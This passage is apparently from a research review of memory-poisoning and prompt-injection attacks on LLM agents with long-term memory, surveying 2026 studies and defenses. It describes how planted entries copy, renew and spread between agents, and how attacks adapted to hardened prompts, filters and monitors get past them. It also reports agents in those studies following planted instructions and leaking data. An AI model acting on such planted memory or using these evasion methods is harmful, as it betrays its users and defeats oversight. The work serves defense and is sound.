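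When Das and colleagues repeated the 100-session test 20 times with the harmless sessions in random order, however, the results varied widely around the average for two of the four memory types. With the type that keeps recent conversation in the context, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the 20 repetitions and much less often in the other six. The same email could therefore affect two users very differently just because they did their work in a different order.

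Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether later agents would act on a goal that an earlier agent had noted. In some settings, they still did so after 100 unrelated sessions. In other settings, an agent in a later session rejected the goal.

### Sessions are not days

None of these experiments measures dwell time in days or months. Sixty sessions might be two days of work for one person and half a year for another. Over half a year, the user might clean out the memory, or the company might replace the model or change how the agent loads notes, none of which happens in the simulations.

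The tasks are also simulated, with small invented inboxes and bank accounts, and nobody in them gets suspicious. A real user who found an unexplained ten-dollar transfer might look into it and end the run early. *MemoryDojo* covers five open-source memory systems, which differ so much that one can't safely infer from them how ChatGPT's or Gemini's memory would perform. It also doesn't separate the effect of a memory system's design from the effect of its settings. For example, Graphiti returned ten relations per search, while Mem0 returned twenty facts.

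### How a planted entry leaves copies

A planted entry can affect a later session directly, or it can lead to new entries that have the same effect. For example, the memory system may store the record of a payment to the attacker as a new memory, or merge the planted note into an older, harmless one.

Yang and colleagues measured this by checking which entries the software loaded. With the unoptimized text, 60 to 82 percent of the sessions that loaded planted content loaded only the original entries. The rest loaded at least one later entry that carried the attacker's meaning, usually alongside an original. With the optimized text, later entries played a larger part:

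| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.6% |
| Graphiti | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Letta | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% |
| Mem0 | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% |
| Memora | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |

The benchmark doesn't feed loaded memories back into the next write, so the software isn't simply saving the same text again each time. A product that saves its loaded notes in the session record might produce more copies.

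Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message can look like an established practice, which would make the agent more likely to comply. The data fit this explanation, since the optimized text produced both more copies and more compliance. But the extra compliance could instead have caused the extra copies, because an agent that complies more often leaves more records of having complied.

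Copies may also be harder to recognize. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) passed toxic messages along chains of agents that summarized them into memory. A standard toxicity classifier rated at least 99 percent of the summaries as clean, yet the hostility carried over to later agents. In one example, a summary turned open hostility into a neutral account of a conflict, and the next agent's reply was openly toxic again. A summary could hide a false instruction about invoices in the same way, although such an instruction differs from toxic language.

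### Why deleting the first entry may not be enough

In the A-MEM runs with optimized text, 63 percent of the sessions that loaded planted content loaded at least one later entry. If the user had deleted the original just before one of those sessions, some of the attacker's meaning would still have reached the context. Deleting it early would have worked better, because many of the copies wouldn't have existed yet. *MemoryDojo* didn't test deletion, so this is only an inference from its figures.

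In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the influence lasts after the original records are deleted, in agents that turn records of past tasks into reusable skills. They planted hostile records, let the system SkillX build skills from them, and gave it 25 tasks that suited the attacker. SkillX selected a harmful skill in 10 of them. They then deleted the original records and repeated the tasks, and SkillX still selected a harmful skill in 8 of them. The skills are stored in a separate library, so deleting the records does not remove the skills.

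These are small numbers from one model, and "harmful" means that a pattern filter and a language model judged the selected skill harmful. No agent carried out a real attack. The same model flagged 98.5 percent of the hostile records but only 11.4 percent of the skills derived from them, so a user who checked the skill library for harmful skills could easily miss them.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can repair their own memory when the user asks them to. It covered 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, including OpenClaw and Hermes. The hostile content stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases, and the agents then repaired 56.1 percent of the poisoned memories. A repair counted only if the agent removed or neutralized the false content and kept every harmless memory it was supposed to keep, so some of the failures may be cases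 where the agent deleted too much.

According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, a fact may exist in logs, summaries, embeddings, shared memories and skills by the time the user wants to delete it. Finding every copy requires a record of which entry came from which, and summarizing often destroys that record. A user who deletes the false invoice preference may therefore be unable to find the invoicing procedure that the agent built from it.

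### An entry that renews itself

Copies in *MemoryDojo* are a side effect of ordinary work, but an attacker can also make copying part of the instruction. A different team, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Zombie Agents* (unrelated to Radware's ZombieAgent). They planted an instruction that sends the agent back to the attacker's web page during later tasks. Each visit puts the hostile text into the context again, and the agent saves it again.

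In a memory that keeps only recent text, ordinary injected instructions disappeared once enough new text had pushed them out, but the self-renewing one was still present after every one of 20 unrelated tasks. In a searchable store of 3,000 entries, the self-renewing attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. The attacker also wrapped the instruction in sentences on many common subjects so that it would turn up in searches on almost any topic. About 23 of the 50 closest matches were hostile.

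The main experiments don't support the paper's description of this as the result of a one-time injection. Before the first test, the agent performed three tasks designed to lead it to the hostile page, and before the second it performed 300 such tasks. The attacker also has to keep the page online, because the renewal depends on it.

The attack succeeded about 77 percent of the time when the system stored raw history, but only 3 to 15 percent of the time when the agent first condensed its experience into lessons. Condensing removes much of the hostile text, but what survives may look like something the agent learned for itself.

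### Spread from one agent to another

When several agents share a memory store, a planted entry can spread without copying itself. A company's support agent might save a false troubleshooting step while handling one employee's request and load it the next day while helping another. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of such systems, measures spread as the share of other agents whose prompts include at least one poisoned entry. It measures survival in the store separately, because an entry can stay there for a long time without reaching other agents.

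The influence can also spread between assistants whose memories are private. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant running on OpenClaw. The assistants couldn't message each other or read each other's memories. They only read, wrote and edited files that their users exchanged. One file contained hostile text. An assistant that read it might save the attacker's message and later put it into another file, passing it on to the next person's assistant.

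In the main version, the attacker also ran an outside service. The hostile text contained an instruction to send every new file to this service, which returned the file with a copy of the text inserted. On average, the attacker's message reached the memories of 38 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 percent with Kimi-K2.6, 85 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and 98 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Almost all affected assistants also sent files to the attacker's service, which is a serious leak even if the message is harmless.

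Assistants that read an infected file adopted the message in 69 percent of cases for Luna and in all cases for DeepSeek. The spread was limited because assistants didn't come across infected files very often. In larger simulations with 30 people, one file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory would not stop such an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the message again from the next infected file.

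The attack depends heavily on the outside service, which a company would block by restricting where its assistants can send data. Without the service, assistants had to reproduce the hostile text from memory, and they often left it out of the files they wrote. When the attack was tested this way on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single file infected 21 percent of assistants, and the attack got past the first assistant in 30 percent of runs.

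The attack was more expensive to develop against stronger models. Finding a text that worked on Luna took 4,002 test jobs, compared with 109 for the easiest model. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point the attack was getting past the first assistant about 20 percent of the time, close to its success rate on Luna at a similar stage.

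## What tests and proofs of defenses show

A poisoned memory is hard to clean up once copies exist, so most proposed defenses try to keep planted entries out or limit what they can do. In the invoice case, a defense could remove the false sentence from the email before the agent reads it, or stop the agent from saving it. It could also label the saved note as a stranger's claim, keep the note out of later contexts, or block the message that carries the copied invoice. *The Price of Safety* (2026) similarly groups published defenses by whether they act when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one, or just before a memory affects a decision.

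### Filters on incoming text

Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt-injection detectors on the attacks in their benchmark, MPBench, and on harmless texts. PromptArmor, which asks a large language model whether a text contains an injection, performed best. It caught 67.7 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless texts. PIGuard flagged only 0.3 percent of the harmless texts but caught just 38.3 percent of the attacks. CommandSans caught 52.3 percent of the attacks but also flagged 45 percent of the harmless texts. DataFilter flagged 53.3 percent of the harmless texts and only 23.0 percent of the attacks.

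PromptArmor caught 84.4 percent of the attacks that contained an explicit instruction, but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like ordinary information, such as a false fact or an invented record of a successful task. An email announcing a supplier's new billing address can be worded identically whether it is true or false, so a filter can't determine from the text who controls the address. A command to remember something is easier to spot because people rarely email each other such commands.

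Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks helped a little. It caught 46.7 percent of the plausible-looking attacks, up from 18.3 percent, but it caught slightly fewer explicit instructions, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3 to 5.3 percent. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks made it slightly worse.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even larger gap when they wrote the same attacks in two tones. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, detected 85 percent of the emails that gave orders and 6 percent of those that politely stated a false fact or made a request. DataFilter detected no emails of either kind.

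A filter also has to check the text that carries the attack. Leong tested six defenses in 5,040 runs on nine open-weight models. Two checked only the user's request, so they never processed the hostile text, which arrived through a document search. Two others checked the retrieved documents, one with a classifier built from 60 examples and one with a very small language model, but both let the text through. Three much stronger models flagged the same text when Leong used them as judges.

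Pulipaka and colleagues got better results. A mid-sized model, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the hostile passages in documents. Simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity also separated poisoned documents from clean ones very well. But most of the attacks in that study told the model to save something, and filters detect that kind of attack most easily.

### Telling the model what not to save

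In prompt hardening, a developer leaves the incoming text unchanged but instructs the model not to save memories at the request of outside content. Marking, also known as spotlighting, puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to form memories from anything inside them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both defenses against their original attack and against a version adapted to the defense. To adapt the attack, they repeated their search for hostile text with access to the defended prompt.

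A simple hardened prompt reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's write rate for behavior goals to zero, but GPT-5.4's rate was still 96.8 percent. The team then had a program repeatedly rewrite the prompt to stop the attacks that got through. The table shows write rates for behavior goals with this optimized prompt and with the simple prompt plus marking.

| Model | No defense | Optimized prompt, original attack | Optimized prompt, adapted attack | Simple prompt and marking, original attack | Simple prompt and marking, adapted attack |
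|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

Both defenses worked on Sonnet and Gemini. On Kimi, the optimized prompt seemed to work until the attack was adapted to it, while marking remained effective. On DeepSeek, marking did little. The optimized prompt almost stopped the original attack there, but the adapted attack succeeded in 25.2 percent of cases (the paper's text gives 21.8 percent). A developer who switches models would therefore need to retest the defense.

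In several cases the adapted attack did worse than the original, as with marking on DeepSeek. An attacker could still use the original text, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate. A more thorough search might find an attack that works better than either.

With both hardened prompts, the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether users could still have the assistant learn from a document, such as by saving the delivery terms in a contract. A strict ban on memories from marked text would presumably prevent this.

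Hardening the system prompt may work less well once a planted entry is already in memory. In Leong's runs, every model had already stored the attacker's rule, which looked like a legal compliance requirement. The system prompt told the agent to check where recalled facts came from and to refuse any that asked it to send data out. The attack still succeeded in 77.8 percent of runs, and seven of the nine models followed the rule.

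### A check before the note is saved

Torres and colleagues put a separate check between the agent and its memory. Their system, AM-Sentry, has three saving policies. The loosest asks a language model whether a note will be useful. The middle one has the model give the note four scores between 0 and 1, for its origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and combines them with a fixed formula:

usefulness = 0.6 × expected use + 0.4 × trust

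vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves the note if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from that sender has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the system rejects it. But a false contact address from the same sender has a vulnerability of only 0.08, and a false fact always has a vulnerability of 0. The vulnerability limit therefore doesn't block the paper's own example of its attack, an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed.

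The middle policy still let 70 to 84 percent of the hostile messages into memory when the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy scores each note on seven points, rejects anything that looks likely to change the agent's behavior, and has a second model check whether the attack has compromised the first model's judgment. It admitted an average of 15 percent of hostile messages on three of the four models, but 77 percent on the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the checklist.

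AM-Sentry can also screen notes again when the agent loads them, removing those that contain directives or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With the strictest policy and this screen, the whole attack succeeded less than 12 percent of the time on average, or 20 percent on Llama. Without a defense, about 98 percent of hostile messages entered memory and about 60 percent affected a later task.

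With the defense in place, the agents' answers in a simulated five-day work week matched the reference answers only slightly less well, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents still mostly chose the right tools. These figures are for the A-Mem memory system, but the others followed a similar pattern. However, the attackers didn't know about the defense. Given how much adapting helped attackers against Kimi's hardened prompt, I expect the 12 percent would rise if they had read the checklist.

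Screening did worse in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which added false statements to an established memory benchmark. A content screen that checked statements before the agent saved them rejected none of the 360 false ones. This fits the results for filters on incoming text, since a false statement looks the same when the agent is about to save it as when it arrived.

Asking the user before saving a memory can help, because the user may know things that aren't in the text. Someone who sees "send invoice copies to this address" and doesn't recognize the address can refuse to save it. But the question has to show the exact content to be saved. When Gemini saved false memories after the user typed "yes", the user had agreed to something else. Users may also approve a plausible note without checking it, and none of these tests measured how often real people would do that.

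### Keeping track of where a note came from

Even if a filter can't tell a true statement from a false one by its wording, the system can treat a stranger's statement differently from the user's. That requires provenance, a record of where each note came from. A label that names only the note's author isn't enough, because agents rewrite what they read. Once the agent has summarized the invoice email, the note is in the agent's own words, so the label would name the agent and omit the attacker.

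*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that records the source of each memory entry and what the agent derived from it. A cryptographic signature on each entry makes tampering detectable, and an append-only log preserves the history. A graph links each entry to the earlier ones that a model used to produce it. The invoicing procedure would link back to the invoice preference, and the preference to the email. The attack succeeded in all six test cases without a defense and in none with MemLineage. But the attacks followed a fixed script, and the tests called no real language model. The results therefore show that the rules work when the graph is correct, but not how reliably the software identifies which source influenced a real model's summary.

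*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) presents a defense that limits what a memory can authorize based on where it came from. A note derived from a stranger's email has no more authority than the email, however often the agent rewrites it. In tests on eight models, reproductions of four published attacks succeeded 38.2 percent of the time without a defense and failed in all 1,152 attempts with this one. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without it. The defense also held after up to eight intervening sessions.

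That result covers only consequential actions, such as sending data to an outsider. By design, the system doesn't stop a planted entry from biasing an answer, and the rate of biased answers remained high. It would stop the copied invoice, but a business could still plant an entry to get itself recommended by an assistant.

The software could also use provenance to choose which notes to load, by adding a bonus to the similarity scores of notes from trusted sources. *Utility Under Attack* found no workable size for this bonus under the conditions it measured. A bonus large enough to matter always ranked a moderately similar trusted note above an untrusted one, even when the untrusted note was true and more relevant. In one test, ranking notes this way had no statistically detectable effect on the attack.

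### Quarantine, expiry and rollback

Quarantine stores an untrusted note but stops it from reaching the agent in the usual way until someone approves it. OpenClaw does a mild version of this by not automatically loading files from untrusted sources. Quarantine is less convenient for the user because a genuine change of address also has to wait for approval.

Expiry deletes a note after a fixed time or number of sessions. This limits how long a planted note stays in memory, but it also deletes useful notes, such as one about the user's allergy. A planted note that copies or renews itself would get around a simple time limit, because each copy or renewal restarts the limit.

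Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory. To use it, someone has to know roughly when the bad write happened, and the agent loses whatever it learned after that point. The rollback would also have to cover skill libraries and anywhere else copies might be. A record like MemLineage's could in principle make the repair more precise by letting the software delete only what came from the hostile email. Yang and colleagues leave systematic testing of defenses to future work, so the long runs in *MemoryDojo* don't show how much expiry or rollback would reduce an attacker's reach.

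The most drastic defense at loading is to stop the agent from reading its memory. Leong removed the tool for recalling stored facts, so the agent could list the facts' names but not read their contents. The attack then failed completely on eight of the nine models, and results for the ninth were too unstable to interpret. But in a separate test on Amazon's Bedrock platform, the attack still succeeded in 32.5 to 97.5 percent of runs on three models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI. These models found the hostile document again in the company's collection and rebuilt the instruction from it. An agent that can search the user's mailbox might likewise find the invoice email again. Blocking recall also removes most of the benefit of giving an agent memory.

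### What SMSR certifies

Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, often called a certificate. *SMSR* (2026) includes a proof that no defense can offer such a guarantee against an adaptive attacker unless it uses provenance. If an attacker can write the same sentence as an honest sender, a rule based only on the sentence must treat both the same way.

SMSR has two parts. The first attaches a code, computed with a secret key, to each note when it is written. The software rejects any note without a valid code, and in the tests this stopped every attack that inserted such notes. This protects against someone who writes directly to the memory files without having the key, but not against the invoice email, because the agent itself saves that false note and gives it a valid code.

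The second part defends against notes with a valid code but false content. The software repeatedly removes some of the notes at random, has the model reach a verdict using the rest, and takes the majority verdict. Suppose two of 20 notes are planted and each round uses five chosen at random. About 55 percent of rounds then contain no planted note, so clean rounds are in the majority. With six planted notes, only about 13 percent of rounds are clean. This type of guarantee therefore holds only if the number of planted notes stays within a limit, and any copies of them that agents make during ordinary work count toward that limit.

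In a test where the agent itself wrote the false notes, SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 percent. The agent completed 90 percent of ordinary tasks with signatures alone and 85 percent with both parts of SMSR. In a direct comparison, A-MemGuard, a defense with no certificate, let through 3.8 percent of attacks, compared with 8.0 percent for SMSR. The certificate gives a guarantee under its assumptions, but it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed in tests.

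### PerMIT's gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines quarantine with confirmation by dividing the work between two models. The protected model plans and uses tools but can't read untrusted memory. A second model can read all of the memory but has no tools. When the second model finds something relevant, the protected model receives only a placeholder for the content. The protected model must go through a gate to read the content or use it in a sensitive action. The gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original request, and the user or another model then accepts or rejects the content.

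In session 3 of the invoice case, the second model would find the note about forwarding, and the protected model would get a placeholder. If the protected model tried to email an invoice to the address behind the placeholder, the gate would show the user that address and the email it came from, and the user could refuse.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about the single-user version and checked the core of both proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The first, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed exactly or something the user approved, character for character, for that particular tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs in which the hidden untrusted content may differ but everything else, including the user's input and the random choices, is the same. If D is everything the gate displayed, including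 the decisions, and B is everything the protected model did, then:

D(run 1) = D(run 2) implies B(run 1) = B(run 2)

An attacker therefore can't change what the protected model does without changing something on the display. The theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, that nobody alters stored content, that the gate displays exactly what it will release, and that an approval expresses the user's authorization.

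The guarantee doesn't cover whether the approved content is true. An approval is also broader than a user might expect, because it lasts and applies whenever the same value is used with the same tool, whatever the task, purpose or other details of the call. If the user approves the attacker's address once for sending email, the agent may later send other documents there without asking again. A single mistaken approval can therefore have the same lasting effect that the system is meant to prevent.

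In tests with attacks from *Trojan Hippo Bench*, none succeeded when a model checked each request at the gate. This result is more impressive for Kimi-K2.5, which without a defense had failed in 80 percent of cases with two of the four memory types, than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had already resisted every attack. Even a gate that accepted everything let through only 0 to 10 percent of attacks, so separating the agent's model from the model at the gate probably provides much of the protection. Nobody has yet searched for hostile text that would persuade the model at the gate, and the paper lists this as an open question.

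The effect on usefulness also depends on the model. On a combined score for seven abilities, GPT-5.4 scored 99 with a searchable store and no defense, but 79 when it acted as its own gatekeeper. The other three models improved, possibly because PerMIT also searches memory differently. In the same comparison, a much stricter defense that restricted tools by rule scored zero with every model because it completely disabled at least one ability.

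People could get tired of approving notes, and Jiang and colleagues have not measured how much effort this would take real users. They propose sharing approvals, so that a note becomes available to everyone once enough users have accepted it. In a simulated community of 120 users, this reduced approvals per user by 38 percent. The risk rose in the simulation when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model probably would.

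### When a new session doesn't start clean

Another way to protect the user is to limit what the model can do if it follows hostile text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, built a mathematical framework called PlanTERS to determine when this works. It covers agents that commit to a plan before they read anything untrusted. A monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or denies each tool call. As a worst case, Dongol assumes that the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows one.

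The framework compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never follows outside instructions. The agent is secure only if, whenever an attacker can use hostile text to tell two possible values of the user's secret apart, some input would let the attacker do the same with the reference agent. If the user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar adds no leak, because an ordinary request would have worked, but an injection that obtains a password reset code does.

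Dongol then proves that, under three assumptions, a simple rule gives security for every plan and every hostile text. Under this rule, which Dongol calls a fence, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, and keeps those tools revoked while that text is in the context. The assumptions are that each injection is a single tool call, that the timing of the model's compliance doesn't depend on the user's secrets, and that the attacker can observe the content and order of messages but not their exact timing.

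An assistant that handles one request after another will eventually need the tools that a defense has removed. Restoring them at the start of a new session is normally safe because the context is empty, but long-term memory can bring hostile text from an earlier session back into it.

Dongol demonstrates this with a model of SpAIware, the attack that made ChatGPT leak conversations through image addresses. In the first session, a web page gets the assistant to save an instruction. The second session begins with an empty context, and the monitor restores the assistant's ability to fetch images. The software then loads the attacker's instruction from memory into the context. The monitor doesn't count this as reading untrusted text, so the assistant can still fetch images. When the user types a message, the assistant fetches an image whose address contains that message.

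The fix is to treat loading the memory as an untrusted read, so the monitor revokes both the image tool and the tool for saving memories as soon as the notes load. The guarantee then holds again for any number of sessions and any memory contents, as long as injections can call only those two tools and the model, if it follows them, eventually returns to its plan.

The monitor greatly limits what the assistant can do. If the memory loads at the start of every session, the assistant can't fetch images or save new memories for the rest of it. A product would need some other way to save notes, perhaps one that stores only what the user types and never passes through the model. Similarly, an email assistant couldn't send a reply after loading its notes if an injection could use the same tool. The definition of security doesn't measure these losses, because the reference agent has the same monitor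 and loses the same tools, so even a monitor that blocked everything would count as secure.

User approval could restore some of the lost functions, but Dongol shows that it has to cover the exact tool call. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injection can use that approval first to send a different message. Approving a specific message allows only that message to go out, but an attacker who can observe exact timing may still learn whether a secret matches it.

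The model of SpAIware cannot show whether a less restrictive repair would work. The assistant could trust its memory but refuse to write to it after reading anything untrusted, which would keep the tools available at the start of each session. Evaluating this repair would require modeling how a write in one session changes what the next session loads, but the model treats the loaded memory as an input that could contain anything.

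### What a benchmark shows and what a proof shows

Dongol proves that no way of marking outside text guarantees that a model will treat it differently, because there could always be a model that treats the marked version exactly like the original. Pulipaka and colleagues found that marking alone reduced Kimi's write rate for behavior goals from 95.0 to 4.8 percent, but DeepSeek's only from 96.2 to 78.8 percent. These results are compatible because the proof covers every possible model, while the benchmark measures how particular models respond to particular texts.

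A defense with a low attack success rate in a benchmark can still fail when attackers adapt to it. Dongol cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve defenses against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. *Utility Under Attack* points out that the rate can also be low because the attack made the memory useless, not because the memory resisted it.

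A proof also holds against new attacks, as long as they stay within its assumptions. But it applies only to products that meet those assumptions, and many don't. PlanTERS excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, as general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes usually do. Its theorem also covers only information leaks, so an injection that made the agent transfer ten dollars or recommend a certain hotel could succeed without violating it.

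Proofs and tests work best together. PerMIT's theorems reduce the problem to whether a person or model makes the right decision at the gate, and only experiments can show how often they do. For SpAIware, the proof shows which tools a monitor has to revoke after the memory loads, and a developer could then measure how many ordinary tasks still work without them.

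## How persistence changes the assessment of a one-off failure

Suppose a developer tests an email agent with the false message about invoices. The agent summarizes the message and forwards nothing, so it passes. But if it also saved a note that the user wants invoices forwarded, the developer has missed the more dangerous part of the attack. How much more dangerous it is depends on what happens in later sessions, and we can estimate this with simple arithmetic.

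### The argument and its premises

The argument for looking beyond the first session has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test of one session counts only the harm in that session.
2. When an agent saves hostile text to memory, that text can do harm in later sessions.
3. So the failure rate in one session can misstate the total harm.

The first premise describes how most researchers test prompt injection. Xie and colleagues point out that the common benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test for the injection and its effect within the same session. Testers could instead open the memory store at the end of the session and check what the agent has saved. They would then know about the write, but not what it leads to.

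The experiments support the second premise, but they show only that a write to memory can lead to later harm, not that it always does. Three of the models in Leong's test stored the attacker's rule but did not act on it as long as the user asked only for a draft.

A tester who ignores later sessions can only underestimate total harm, because the total includes the harm in the first session. The size of the error is hard to predict, so no standard correction would work. In *MemoryDojo*, some combinations of model and memory system failed more often in later sessions than at exposure, and others failed far less often.

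### Expected affected sessions per exposure

Let w be the write rate, the chance that one exposure leaves a planted entry in memory. Number the later sessions from 1 to n. For session k, let r_k be the chance that the software loads the entry, given that the write succeeded. Let u_k be the chance that the agent follows the entry, given that the software has loaded it. The chance that session k goes wrong is then w × r_k × u_k. Adding up the later sessions gives the expected number of affected sessions per exposure:

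E = w × (r_1 × u_1 + r_2 × u_2 + ... + r_n × u_n)

If each of the three rates is one half, one exposure affects an average of five out of 40 later sessions. Copies of the entry count too, since a session is affected whether the agent reads the original or a copy. If the user deletes the entry and all its copies, r_k is zero from then on.

The sum holds even if success in one session makes success in the next more likely, because averages add up whether or not sessions are independent. But calculating per-run reach from the same rates requires knowing how strongly successes cluster.

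Xie and colleagues multiply the same three rates to get their overall success rate, which is the formula for a single later session chosen to suit the attack. Figures from other papers need more care. The retrieval rate that Yang and colleagues report covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the write failed, so it already includes the write rate, w. For Mem0 with the unoptimized text, multiplying the retrieval rate of 56.7 percent by the use rate of 13.9 percent gives the measured per-session reach of 7.9 percent. Multiplying by w again would count the failed writes twice and give 4.8 percent.

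Multiplying per-session reach by the number of later sessions is easier with their data. The 93 runs in a single setting contain 709 later sessions, about 7.6 per exposure. The table gives the results for the optimized text per 100 exposures.

| Model and memory system | Harmful exposure sessions | Harmful later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti | 51 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Mem0 | 65 | 15 |
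| GPT-5.4-mini, Memora | 72 | 371 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, Graphiti | 4 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, A-MEM | 19 | 335 |

A buyer who compared only the exposure sessions would choose Luna with A-MEM over GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti, but Luna with A-MEM had nearly seven times as many harmful sessions over the whole run. On GPT-5.4-mini, Mem0 and Memora look similar at exposure, but Memora had about 25 times as many harmful sessions afterwards.

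In these totals, a biased hotel recommendation counts the same as an unauthorized bank transfer. Comparing the damage would require weighting each affected session by the harm that resulted.

### An illustrative year of documents

The number of later sessions depends on the dwell time, which is how long the entry stays in memory and can still affect the agent. The figures in this example are invented to show the effect of dwell time, not to estimate how common attacks are.

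If an agent reads ten outside documents a day, one in 10,000 such documents is hostile, and half of the hostile ones leave a planted entry in its memory, the agent will store about one planted entry every five and a half years (10 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 a day).

Suppose first that the agent has no long-term memory, and that half of the hostile documents instead take over the session in which the agent reads them. If a session lasts an hour, the attacker influences the agent for 0.0005 × 1/24 of the time, which is about 0.002 percent, or eleven minutes a year.

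Now suppose that the agent has memory and each planted entry stays for a year. On any given day, the memory is clean only if no bad write has happened in the last 365 days. The chance of getting through one day without a bad write is 0.9995. The chance of getting through 365 days in a row is 0.9995 to the power of 365, which is very close to exp(-0.0005 × 365), or 83 percent. The chance that at least one planted entry is present is therefore:

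1 - exp(-0.0005 × 365) ≈ 17%

A new agent starts below this level, reaches about 9 percent after six months, and settles at 17 percent after a year. The figure would settle at 1.5 percent if entries lasted only 30 days, and at 0.35 percent if they lasted a week.

The share of hostile documents matters just as much, and the field evidence gives no basis for choosing a value. The chance after a year would be 1.8 percent with one hostile document in 100,000 and 84 percent with one in 1,000.

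The calculation also assumes that hostile documents arrive independently and at a constant rate. In practice they may come in batches, for example when an attacker sends the same user five versions of an email. For the same average number of entries, batches leave more users with none and a few users with several. The rate may also change as attackers improve their texts and vendors improve their filters. The assumption of a fixed dwell time matters less, because with independent arrivals at a constant rate, the settled figure depends only on the average dwell time. It would still be 17 percent if some entries stayed for a month and others for several years, as long as the average was one year.

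A planted entry does no harm while it is unused. Suppose the user has five sessions a day, the software loads a planted entry in a tenth of them, and the agent follows it half the time. An entry then affects 5 percent of the sessions during its year in memory. There are 0.18 planted entries per user on average, so about 0.9 percent of all sessions go wrong, or 17 per user a year. These sessions are very unevenly distributed, since a user with one planted entry would have about 91 of them while most users would have none.

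If the software loads the entry in only 1 percent of sessions and the agent follows it in a tenth of those, the average falls to one bad session in three years. That risk is small, but it is still nearly twice the risk from the same documents without memory. An entry stays in memory for a year, or 1,825 sessions, and the agent has to follow it in only one of them for it to do as much harm as taking over a single session.

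### What else changes after the failure

A planted entry can take effect long after the attacker has gone. In the threat model that Xie and colleagues use, the attacker doesn't need to be present then or to know beforehand what the user will ask. Blocking the sender of the invoice email or taking down a hostile web page would therefore not protect the user in session 3. The main exceptions are attacks that still need something outside the memory, such as a server to receive stolen data.

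The log of the harmful session doesn't include the source either. It contains the user's request, the loaded note and the agent's actions, but the email is in the log of session 1, if that log still exists. The harmful session may also look like a success. Xie and colleagues note that one session can achieve both the user's aim and the attacker's, as when the client receives the invoice and the attacker receives a copy.

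Because the hostile content has to enter the context again, a defender gets a second chance to catch it. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source filters, first on the original hostile request and then on the planted content when it reappeared in a later session. The second test covered only attacks that had been saved to memory and had reached the context. PIGuard caught 14.8 percent the first time and 36.2 percent the second, and Prompt-Guard-86M caught 3.7 and 15.3 percent. The other two caught only 0.4 percent the second time. A second check evidently helps with some filters, but even the best one missed almost two thirds of the planted content.

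Fixing the input route doesn't remove the entries that already came through it. In the example without memory, the danger ends within an hour of the fix. With a dwell time of one year, the chance that an agent has a planted entry is still about 15 percent one month after the fix and 9 percent after six months. A vendor that closes such a route would also have to find the memories that agents saved while it was open.

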